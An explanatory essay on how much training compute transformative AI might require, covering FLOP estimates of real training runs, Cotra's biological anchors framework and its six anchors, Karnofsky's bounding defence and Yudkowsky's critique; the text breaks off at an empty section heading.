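# How much computing power would training transformative AI take? Uncertainty, long tails and upper bounds

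## What a compute requirement is and why forecasts use one

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasts of when it will arrive start from computing power, or compute, because training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which forecasters can count and price. They can estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and how much developers will be able to afford each year, then find the first year in which developers could afford enough.

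The compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce transformative AI using the algorithms of a given year. Published estimates run from about 1e27 operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) to beyond 1e41, and some people think no amount would be enough. These estimates span about fourteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the highest is roughly 100 trillion times the lowest.

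### What a training run is

Forecasts measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that the computer stores the numbers involved in a kind of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, like miles and miles per hour. Writers often use "FLOPS" for either.

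*Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay guide to one of the main forecasts, contrasts training with ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes out every step. In training, a neural network starts in a random state and makes guesses about many examples, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings so that similar guesses come out better. A language model guesses the next word of a text. A training run is one such process from start to finish. It takes more computation when the network is bigger, because a bigger network does more arithmetic per guess, and when the task requires more guesses.

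You can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and their speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost about $490 million, for a total of about 5e26 FLOP. That works out to about 2e18 operations per chip-hour and about 1e18 per dollar. Dividing any compute requirement by the per-dollar figure gives a rough price.

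### How large real runs are

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3e21 to 5e21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3e23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 1e27 |

All the models here except Grok 4 are OpenAI's. Through GPT-4, each generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required about 1e27 FLOP.

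Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from the size of the network and of its training data when the developer has disclosed both. For GPT-4, it used the hardware and the length of the training run. When it has neither kind of information, it infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this last method on models with known totals, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an order of magnitude. The uncertainty about how much compute existing models took is small compared with the uncertainty about how much transformative AI would need.

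The figure for GPT-6 Astra, the newest entry, is among the least certain. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts it at nearly 1e27 operations but warns that its figures are estimates, because the large companies give no details of their training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces the same number to a New York Times feature of October 2026. It can be partly checked against Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which reports 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That is around 250 million chip-hours, so 1e27 FLOP would mean about twice Grok 4's rate per chip, which is believable for newer hardware. Still, in late September 2026, after Astra's release, Epoch AI continued to list Grok 4 as the largest known run. It seems safest to say that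 the largest runs of 2026 are somewhere near 1e27 and that nobody outside the companies can give a much more precise estimate.

Actual training runs have reached the lowest published estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI. This may be alarming, or it may only show that the lowest estimates were too low, depending on how much one trusts the estimates.

### The three-part comparison

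These forecasts follow the pattern of a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes the core of Cotra's report as a model with three factors. The first is the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less arithmetic. The third is the size of the biggest training run, which grows as chips get cheaper and developers spend more.

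Forecasters fix the algorithms at 2020, even though nobody intends to build transformative AI with 2020 methods, so that they can estimate how hard the problem is without also having to guess how much algorithms will improve. Two estimates are therefore comparable only if they assume algorithms from the same year. A requirement of 1e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and one of 1e31 FLOP with 2026 algorithms might reflect the same opinion.

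The compute a developer can buy is its budget multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. At Grok 4's rate, a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost about $1 trillion, and one of 1e36 about a million trillion. In 2021, at the prices of that time, Karnofsky also arrived at a million trillion dollars for training a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where every attempt takes days, weeks or months of thought, and he noted that this far exceeds the world's total wealth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows a little over fivefold a year, in line with Epoch's separate finding that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

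Suppose, as an invented example, that training transformative AI would take 1e30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, and that the largest training run developers can afford in 2026 is 1e27 FLOP. Suppose also that affordable compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms halve the requirement each year. The halving is a round number, since the true rate is disputed. After one year, developers can afford 5e27 FLOP and the requirement is 5e29. After two years, they can afford 2.5e28 and the requirement is 2.5e29. After three years, both are 1.25e29, so the forecast date is 2029.

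An equivalent method holds the requirement fixed and counts algorithmic progress as an increase in compute. In 2029, a physical compute of 1.25e29 achieves what would have taken eight times as much in 2026, so its effective compute, measured in 2026 terms, is 1e30. Many authors prefer this method.

Even the inputs based on data are somewhat uncertain. Epoch's fivefold growth rate describes a trend among the top five models, but the record training runs have lately grown more slowly, at about threefold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in September 2026. Using that rate in the example makes the date almost a year later.

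A larger problem with a high requirement is that spending has to level off long before the trends close the gap. With a requirement of 1e36 instead of 1e30, the same trends would take nine years to close it. But if the cost of a run grew 3.5-fold a year for nine years, it would rise from between $500 million and $1 billion, the cost of Astra, to $40 trillion or more, which exceeds the yearly output of the United States. Cotra assumed, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report, that developers would spend no more than 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Once spending reaches such a ceiling, only cheaper chips and better algorithms narrow the gap, and they do so much more slowly.

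### Why compute, and what it leaves out

AI development also needs data and ideas, but forecasters focus on compute partly because it has a standard unit, the FLOP, and the other two do not. Epoch's summary also gives three substantive reasons. First, several designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Second, compute had grown far more than algorithmic efficiency. In 2022, Epoch put the growth in compute at a factor of ten billion since 2010 and the growth in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of 44 since 2012. Third, experiments with increasingly large models had found that performance improves predictably with scale.

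Compute may still not be the bottleneck. Karnofsky notes that a training run also needs researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest, a way to give the system an enormous number of attempts at the task that matters. It is not clear how to give a network a million tries at running a research programme. If this is the main obstacle, developers could have the required compute for years without producing transformative AI.

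The forecast date could also be too late. Cotra asks about one route, training a single very large model by fairly crude methods. A cheaper route may exist, perhaps through many specialised systems working together, or through AI that falls short of transformative but speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Epoch's summary therefore suggests treating the date when the brute-force route becomes affordable as a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI would probably have arrived by some route. That seems right only if the brute-force route would work.

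Forecasters also differ in which AI system they estimate the compute for. Cotra's target is a "transformative model", a single model which, run in many copies, would change the world's course as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's is systems able to automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Davidson's is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as several together. These targets are similar, but the choice of target can matter a good deal. Davidson's best guess is that AGI requires 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If he is right, two people who agree on every technical fact could still give estimates four orders of magnitude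 apart, because one of them counts the less capable AI as transformative.

### Why the requirement is a distribution

Forecasters spread their probability over orders of magnitude because no single number for the requirement is defensible. Estimates come from multiplying several uncertain quantities, so their errors multiply too. In Cotra's model, one input alone, the amount of experience a system must go through to get one useful training signal, could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because an error of 1e30 FLOP means little without knowing whether the true figure is 1e30 or 1e40, while an error of a factor of a thousand means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

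Someone who believes that the requirement is between 1e27 and 1e37, but has no idea where, can give a 10% probability to each order of magnitude in that range (1e27 to 1e28, 1e28 to 1e29, and so on). This is a log-uniform distribution. Its median is 1e32, so the requirement is as likely to be below 1e32 as above it. The tenth percentile is 1e28, meaning there is a 10% chance that the requirement is at or below that number, and the ninetieth is 1e36. Spreading the probability evenly over the plain numbers instead would put 90% of it between 1e36 and 1e37, because nine-tenths of the numbers below 1e37 are above 1e36.

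Now suppose this person suspects that the whole approach may underrate the problem. She takes two marbles from each box, twenty in all. She puts one in each of ten further boxes, running from 1e37 to 1e47, and the other ten in a jar labelled "no amount would be enough". This creates a long tail: probability spread thinly over requirements far above the median, including the possibility that no amount suffices. The tenth percentile hardly moves, from 1e28 to about 2e28. The median rises by a little over one order of magnitude, to about 2e33. The ninetieth percentile rises from 1e36 to 1e47.

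A modest probability that no amount of compute would be enough therefore leaves the low end of the range almost unchanged but makes the high end nearly meaningless. It also leaves the distribution without a finite average, which is why careful forecasts state medians and percentiles. A median quoted alone can still mislead. Davidson's is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and two people could share that median while disagreeing entirely about how likely it is that no amount would be enough. Published models do allow for this kind of doubt. Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the case in which all her biological comparisons fall well short of what is needed, and Davidson's account of the framework explicitly includes a "no amount would be enough" category.

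Forecasters disagree mostly about how much probability to put on very large compute requirements, and how much to leave outside the range they consider. This raises the questions of why people who have read the same evidence differ by so many orders of magnitude, whether anything caps the requirement, and how the remaining uncertainty affects forecasts of dates. Evolution might provide a cap, since it produced intelligence with a finite amount of computation. The uncertainty affects dates because each additional order of magnitude adds about a year while developers' spending is growing, and considerably longer once it stops growing.

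## The view that biology gives a usable range

Forecasters compared computers with the brain long before Cotra did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described a tradition from the 1990s, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These writers estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then asked when a computer that powerful would cost only $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they underestimated the computation needed to find a program that would make such a computer work like a brain. Finding the program may take far more computation than running it.

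Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed for that search, which in machine learning is training. She asked how much compute it would take to train a model roughly as powerful as a human brain, given how training compute has grown with model size so far. She also considered other biological quantities, from the computation in one childhood to the computation in all of animal evolution. This gave her six estimates, which she calls biological anchors, with medians from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP.

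Cotra said in the interview that she used biology, rather than extrapolating from what AI has already achieved, because nobody agrees on how to measure achievement. She had heard people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. She had also heard that AI had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language, so putting these together would take only a couple of years. The computation in a brain is also hard to estimate, but it is at least a quantity, and she thought it narrowed the possibilities.

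She also thought that opinion had split into two camps without good reason. Some people expected human-level AI any day because computers were already about as powerful as brains. Others thought that deep learning could never produce it and that it was perhaps 70 years away. Training a brain-sized model could take much more computing power than running one, but not so much that training stays infeasible for many decades. This is a reason to put more probability on dates between those two views.

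### The formula

For a neural network, Cotra estimates training compute as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second, as Epoch AI explains it, is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is however long the model takes to get through three or four words.
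- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that training sets.
- K and α are constants that turn the number of parameters into the number of data points, K × P^α.

The formula therefore multiplies the number of data points by the length of each one and by the computation the model does per second.

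Cotra's central estimate of F is 1e16, ten times her central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, which is itself in dispute. A transformative model need not do everything a person can do, which might save a factor of ten. But she allows a couple of orders of magnitude in the other direction because engineers usually do worse than evolution. Eyes have better resolution than cameras in a smaller space and take far less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture.

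To get from F to P, she looked at existing neural networks, which typically do 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input they process. She expected a transformative model running at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since synapses fire, people speak and read, and skilled players react at roughly those rates. These figures imply between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Developers have a reason to keep the number down, because models with fewer parameters need less data, and she settled on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

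The constants K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 come from Part 2 of Cotra's report. With α at 0.8, a network with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who measured how language models improve as they grow from 100,000 parameters to a billion. The GPT-3 paper then extended the pattern to 175 billion. Older theoretical results also suggested that the data a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its size. Cotra gave her estimates wide error bars, partly because researchers had tested the pattern on only a few kinds of model. Her extrapolation extends to models more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

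With F = 1e16 and H = 32 seconds, the model has 3e14 parameters. Raising that number to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. At 32 subjective seconds each, the model needs about 2e16 seconds of experience, which is more than 600 million years. Multiplying by 1e16 operations per second gives 2e32 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this case is about 1e31, roughly twenty times lower. An exact match was unlikely because she drew each input from a probability distribution, and multiplying the medians of skewed distributions does not generally give the median of the product. The same arithmetic also exceeds her medians for longer horizons, by a factor of about seven at 8.8 hours and two at one year. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives the short-horizon median as 1e32. It seems best to treat all of her medians as accurate to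 no better than about an order of magnitude.

An error of one order of magnitude in the brain estimate changes the estimate of training compute by almost two. If the model has to be ten times bigger, it does ten times as much arithmetic per second, and because it has ten times as many parameters, it needs 6.3 times as much data. Training then takes about 63 times as much compute. In the interview, Cotra called the brain's computing power the most important number in the model and the effective horizon length the second most important.

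### What counts as a data point

Cotra was less sure of H than of any other input. Because H multiplies the total, its range of one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) makes the requirement vary by nine orders of magnitude.

A language model that predicts the next word is scored on each prediction immediately, so each word is a data point. A system that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and is scored only at the end, on whether it won, gets one data point every ten minutes. A student who works on a hard maths problem for an hour before looking up the answer gets one an hour. At the extreme, natural selection gets one data point from an animal's whole life, namely whether it reproduced. Epoch AI defines the effective horizon length more generally, as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

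Cotra distinguished this delay from ordinary noise. An image classifier that got feedback on only one image in ten would need more images, but it could process them all in parallel. She was willing to assume that measurements of existing models already include this kind of noise, but not that they include delay, because horizons seemed to be getting longer. In 2015, systems that played Atari games were trained to perform well over the next seven seconds. By 2020, the horizon for systems that played complex strategy games was minutes, and real jobs would presumably require longer ones.

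Cotra's argument for very long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3 read about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost every language-based job. Cotra doubted that a single model could transform the economy unless it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would have to do a wide range of jobs or the hardest parts of research, and both require learning things that were not in its training data. She defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles about every two and a half years.

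Researchers had used the standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. Cotra therefore thought they were unlikely to write by hand a learning procedure as good as a human's, and would more probably have to use the slow procedure to find a model with its own, faster way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done something similar in producing animals that learn well, with feedback arriving over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes a similar amount of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better, each data point will be months or years long.

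Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra used her formula to argue that this was to be expected. Suppose researchers want a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. People need an hour or more, so H is 3,600 seconds. Suppose also that the model has to be bigger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Training then takes about 2e25 FLOP. (Her printed calculation has 1e11 where the number of parameters should be, but 3e9 is the value that gives her answer.) That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which is a lot to spend on a program that learns video games quickly. The lack of success is therefore consistent with her view, but it would also be consistent with meta-learning not working however much was spent on it.

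Cotra gives several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. Human overseers can reward behaviour now that will pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. People also reach long-term decisions, such as whether to sell a company, through a chain of short steps of reasoning, and a model might learn the steps and string them together. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to longer ones, since a model that has learned the rules of addition on short numbers can add long ones. The long-term part of a task may also be the easy part. Games of the strategy game Dota last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system got good enough to beat people with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

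She expected researchers to need years of practice before they could exploit these tricks fully, so she found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would have shifted probability towards shorter horizons over time.

Most useful tasks mix short and long horizons, so one also has to decide how to average them. If 1% of the data points must each last a year, the average data point lasts at least about 3.7 days, even if the rest take no time. Cotra was at first sympathetic to the idea that a small share of long-horizon training would therefore use most of the computing power. Other people told her that learning to predict what comes next is nearly all of the difficulty, and that a model then needs very little extra training for long tasks. She ended up very uncertain.

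She also built a simple compromise model in which skills learned at one timescale partly transfer to the next. The horizons increase by factors of ten from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. Her results follow if the longest horizon takes whatever remains. With q at 0.2, about 13% of the data goes to the billion-second horizon, and the average data point lasts 4.4 years. With q at 0.8, only about one data point in two million is that long, and the average falls to 15 minutes. The averages differ by a factor of about 150,000, so changing the estimate of q, which nobody has measured, can change the compute requirement by more than five orders of magnitude.

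Later work has somewhat clarified the horizon's effect but has not settled its value. In *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, suggest that longer horizons raise compute requirements less than one would naively expect. But that result doesn't account for sparse rewards, which could raise the requirements again. The experiments also give some support to the form of Cotra's formula, since compute still rose as a power of model size with a similar exponent, while the multiplier varied a lot between environments.

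*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is more sceptical. It estimates, on intuitive grounds, that running a company could have a horizon up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. But developers can first train a model on another task, or on progressively harder versions of the same task, and then need much less data from the task itself. The horizon therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and the review concludes that using it to make numerical predictions of compute is "quite hard".

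In 2021, Cotra said that nobody had directly studied effective horizon length. She said she would put a lot more weight on short horizons if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies. In such a game, good players need an hour per level and get no feedback until they finish.

### The six anchors

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three equal parts on a log scale and treated each as a separate anchor. With the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, this makes six. She weighted each anchor by her probability that it gives roughly the right distribution for the minimum compute needed.

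| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
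| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

**Lifetime.** A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. This would be roughly the requirement if machines learned as efficiently as children. Even assuming this anchor was right, Cotra raised the median to 1e27, for three reasons. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Children may also be born with a head start, such as an instinctive grasp of faces or of how objects move. Finally, a rough comparison suggested that human-made technologies cost three to five orders of magnitude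 more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and she thought manufacturing was the closest analogy to training. She then removed the amounts that looked implausibly low, which raised the median again, to 1e28.

She still gave this anchor only 5%. It would be right only if a model far smaller than a brain were enough, or if researchers found a way for a large model to learn from vastly less data than existing ones need. She had heard people argue that a well-chosen curriculum could cut the data needed by that much, but was not convinced.

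The **short-horizon** anchor assumes a brain-sized network that gets all the feedback it needs within minutes. Cotra thought such networks could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient. Her examples were customer service, routine coding, scheduling, and repetitive but fiddly factory work. It is less clear whether such a model could transform the economy by itself, since it might never learn to plan or to master a new field. Several researchers told her that predicting what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She gave this anchor a weight of 20%.

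**Medium horizon.** She gave this the most weight, 30%. Much professional work comes in episodes of hours or days, such as a venture capitalist researching a company before deciding whether to invest, or a doctor or lawyer advising on a new case. Even if the natural horizon for learning new skills is several months, she found it quite plausible that human feedback and the other shortcuts could cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Cutting it to seconds would take a factor of 100,000 to a million.

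**Long horizon.** This case assumes a network like today's, ten times the size of a brain, that has to learn from year-long experiences without any shortcut. Cotra calls it the "naive default" and thinks it errs on the conservative side. Training at human speed would take too long, so the model would have to go through its experience thousands of times faster than a person and interact with people for only a tiny part of it. In one version she sketches, agents compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time.

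She put about 80% on this anchor, or one requiring less computing power, being enough. She could see how someone might say one in three, but not much lower. The requirement would be higher only if training kept getting stuck before it produced a model that could do the job, or if her estimates of the model's size or the amount of data were far too low. She thought both were possible but saw no strong reason to be confident of either.

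The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the 3e14 parameters of a brain-sized network. Evolution searched over genomes rather than over every possible arrangement of a brain, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. The genome anchor keeps F at 1e16 and the horizon between 1 and 32 years, but needs data for only 7.5e8 parameters, so its median is more than four orders of magnitude below that of the long-horizon anchor.

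Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a network soon. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network, and someone would have to work out how so few numbers could specify so large a brain. She was more sympathetic to using the genome to estimate how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon, but she argued against this version too. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so on this view the video-game learner from earlier would have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried various ways to build fast learners, and none had got that far.

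**Evolution.** The last anchor assumes that human methods are no better than natural selection, so researchers would need as much computation as animal brains have performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. Cotra skewed this distribution towards lower values because she thought there was a substantial chance that less would be enough. When she turned the requirement into dates, she assumed, somewhat conservatively, that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than this anchor predicts.

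### Cutting off the low end

Some of these distributions gave a fair amount of probability to requirements that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought this was implausible. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. If transformative AI could have been trained for that price, or even a good deal more, she would have expected somebody to have already built it, or at least something with a massive economic effect.

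She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used for AlphaStar, to about zero. She made no change above 1e27. In between, the discount shrank steadily with each order of magnitude and was about half at 1e25. In the interview, she said she found a cost of $1 million almost impossible to believe, while at $30 billion she was indifferent about whether somebody would already have paid it. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5% of any other's.

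People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she was giving markets too much credit. She conceded that she was "sort of" ruling out their view in advance, though not absolutely. The objection seems fair to me for the upper part of the range. In 2020 very few people believed that a billion-dollar training run would produce anything remarkable, so the fact that no company had paid for one was weak evidence about what it would have done.

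Actual training runs provide better evidence by 2026. The largest now use nearly 1e27 FLOP. Even if better algorithms have only halved the compute requirement each year for six years, such a run is equivalent to about 6e28 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, yet no model has made the economy grow ten times faster. This is evidence against the lower half of the lifetime anchor and the lowest part of the short-horizon anchor. It does not refute the lifetime anchor, because a model can fall short for reasons other than compute and its effects may take time to appear. The overall forecast changes little, since Cotra had put so little weight on these low values.

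### How much depends on judgement

Cotra's combined distribution for the compute required covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Much of that width comes from the horizon length, since the three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight and differ only in horizon length. Their medians span seven orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about model size widens each anchor's distribution, and the lifetime and evolution anchors extend the range at both ends.

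How the probability is spread within this range depends on the weights, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise. Nearly all the criticism she had received by 2021 was about the weights, and few critics disputed the distribution for any particular anchor. Some thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, while others thought nothing that used less compute than evolution would work.

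Cotra checked how much the weights matter. Giving all the anchors equal weight led to a similar median date and a similar probability of transformative AI within 30 years. So did keeping only the three neural network anchors and weighting them equally. But when her interviewer, Filan, pressed her, she agreed that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years. This is because the near-term probability comes almost entirely from the anchors that require the least computing power, and equal weights would roughly triple the lifetime anchor's share. The early part of the forecast, which Cotra said mattered more to her employer's decisions, is therefore more sensitive to the weights than the middle.

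Calling these numbers requirements "with 2020 algorithms" is also odd, because the argument behind them is nearly timeless, as Cotra admitted. Apart from some advances in neuroscience, someone could have made the same estimate of the brain in 1950 or 1960, combined it with early theory about how much data a model needs, and arrived at a similar figure for the algorithms of that time. But the requirement should have been higher then, because algorithms were worse. Cotra replied that comparisons like the one between cameras and eyes do change from decade to decade, and that she had made her distribution for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference. That is a reasonable answer if algorithms improve slowly, but the year of the estimate matters more if they improve quickly.

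### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that the method is very useful even though he fully accepts the most obvious objection to it, which is that nobody will build transformative AI by training one enormous network through brute trial and error on year-long tasks. He writes that AI "almost certainly won't" develop in the way the method supposes, and he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out.

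He guesses that narrow systems will prove valuable first and bring in money, attention and data about how people use them, which developers will use to make the systems broader until some combination of them is transformative. This could happen much sooner than Cotra's model implies if there is a breakthrough in algorithms, or much later because it is difficult to give a system enough attempts at the crucial tasks.

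Karnofsky contrasts the method with climate models, which as he understands them try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year, but he argues that it can show which claims about timing would be hard to defend. If the projections are right, developers will eventually be able to afford extremely large training runs, arguably the largest anyone could need. If something other than compute is then limiting AI, a great deal of money and talent will be available to fix it, and there will probably be decades to do it.

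On this basis he gives ranges within which he could sympathise with someone who disagreed with him:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

The numbers are partly informal. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered his estimate to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof.

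I think this defence succeeds against the complaint that the method describes an unrealistic way to build AI. An engineer can show that a bridge is affordable by pricing a crude design that nobody intends to use, as long as that design would stand up. Similarly, Karnofsky's later bounds depend on brute-force training working at something like the scale Cotra estimates, or at least on the other obstacles being overcome once compute is plentiful. Someone who thinks that even 1e41 FLOP would not be enough has no reason to accept the bounds.

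The bounds are weaker on the early side. Knowing that one method would work with a huge amount of computing power doesn't tell us whether another would work with far less, so the case against transformative AI by 2036 has to rest on other grounds. Karnofsky relies partly on the possibility that long horizons matter. He also thinks 15 years may be too short to assemble the right training data, and he sees no particular reason to expect a completely new approach in that time. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error in Cotra's forecast was to expect algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did, which suggests caution about arguments against an early date.

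## The view that biological comparisons say very little

Karnofsky's bounds depend on brute-force training working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about dates for human-level AI since the 1990s, thinks that nobody knows whether it would work and that studying brains is not a way to find out. Yudkowsky (2021) makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through invented conversations with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. The lines he gives to Open Philanthropy are his guesses at its position.

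### Brains as evidence about machines

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

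Yudkowsky thinks Moravec needed to know three things: how much computing power would be available, how much researchers would know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first and nothing for the other two. Biology shows how much computing power natural selection needed, which is a different quantity from how much engineers need using their own methods.

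Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. The inference is obviously bad because people know how differently brains and computers use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch currents through transistors. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because nobody knows the details of how either one uses it.

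Learning one quantity should change an estimate of another only if the two are correlated. In Cotra's formula, the training requirement rises steeply with the estimate of the brain's computing power, but if Yudkowsky is right, that estimate should hardly change the training requirement.

The analogy with energy is imperfect, because a computer that simulated a brain closely enough could do what the brain does. The brain's computation therefore has some bearing on how much computation a human-level system needs to run, and no similar argument applies to the brain's power use. But the argument helps much less with the computation needed for training, which is what Cotra was estimating.

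New methods can also make an old estimate irrelevant. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning competition that was running in 2006. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. Nobody then had a standard way to turn more computing power into better results, so its makers did not train one big model. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones did not work. Training a system with millions of times the computation used to run it became normal only after deep learning took over. Moravec had left training out of his estimate because most AI programs of his time had no training phase. Yudkowsky suspects that Cotra's parameters and training examples will look just as dated, and that the first AGI may not have the properties she estimated.

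Cotra accounted for better algorithms by assuming that the compute requirement halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky thinks a steady rate describes algorithmic progress badly. Projected back from 2021 to 2006, this rate seems to imply that researchers could match any modern system using methods from before deep learning and about fifty times the compute, which he finds absurd. He concedes that he may not understand how to apply the model to the past, and he leaves Open Philanthropy's reply blank because he cannot predict it.

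### Why he expects AI sooner

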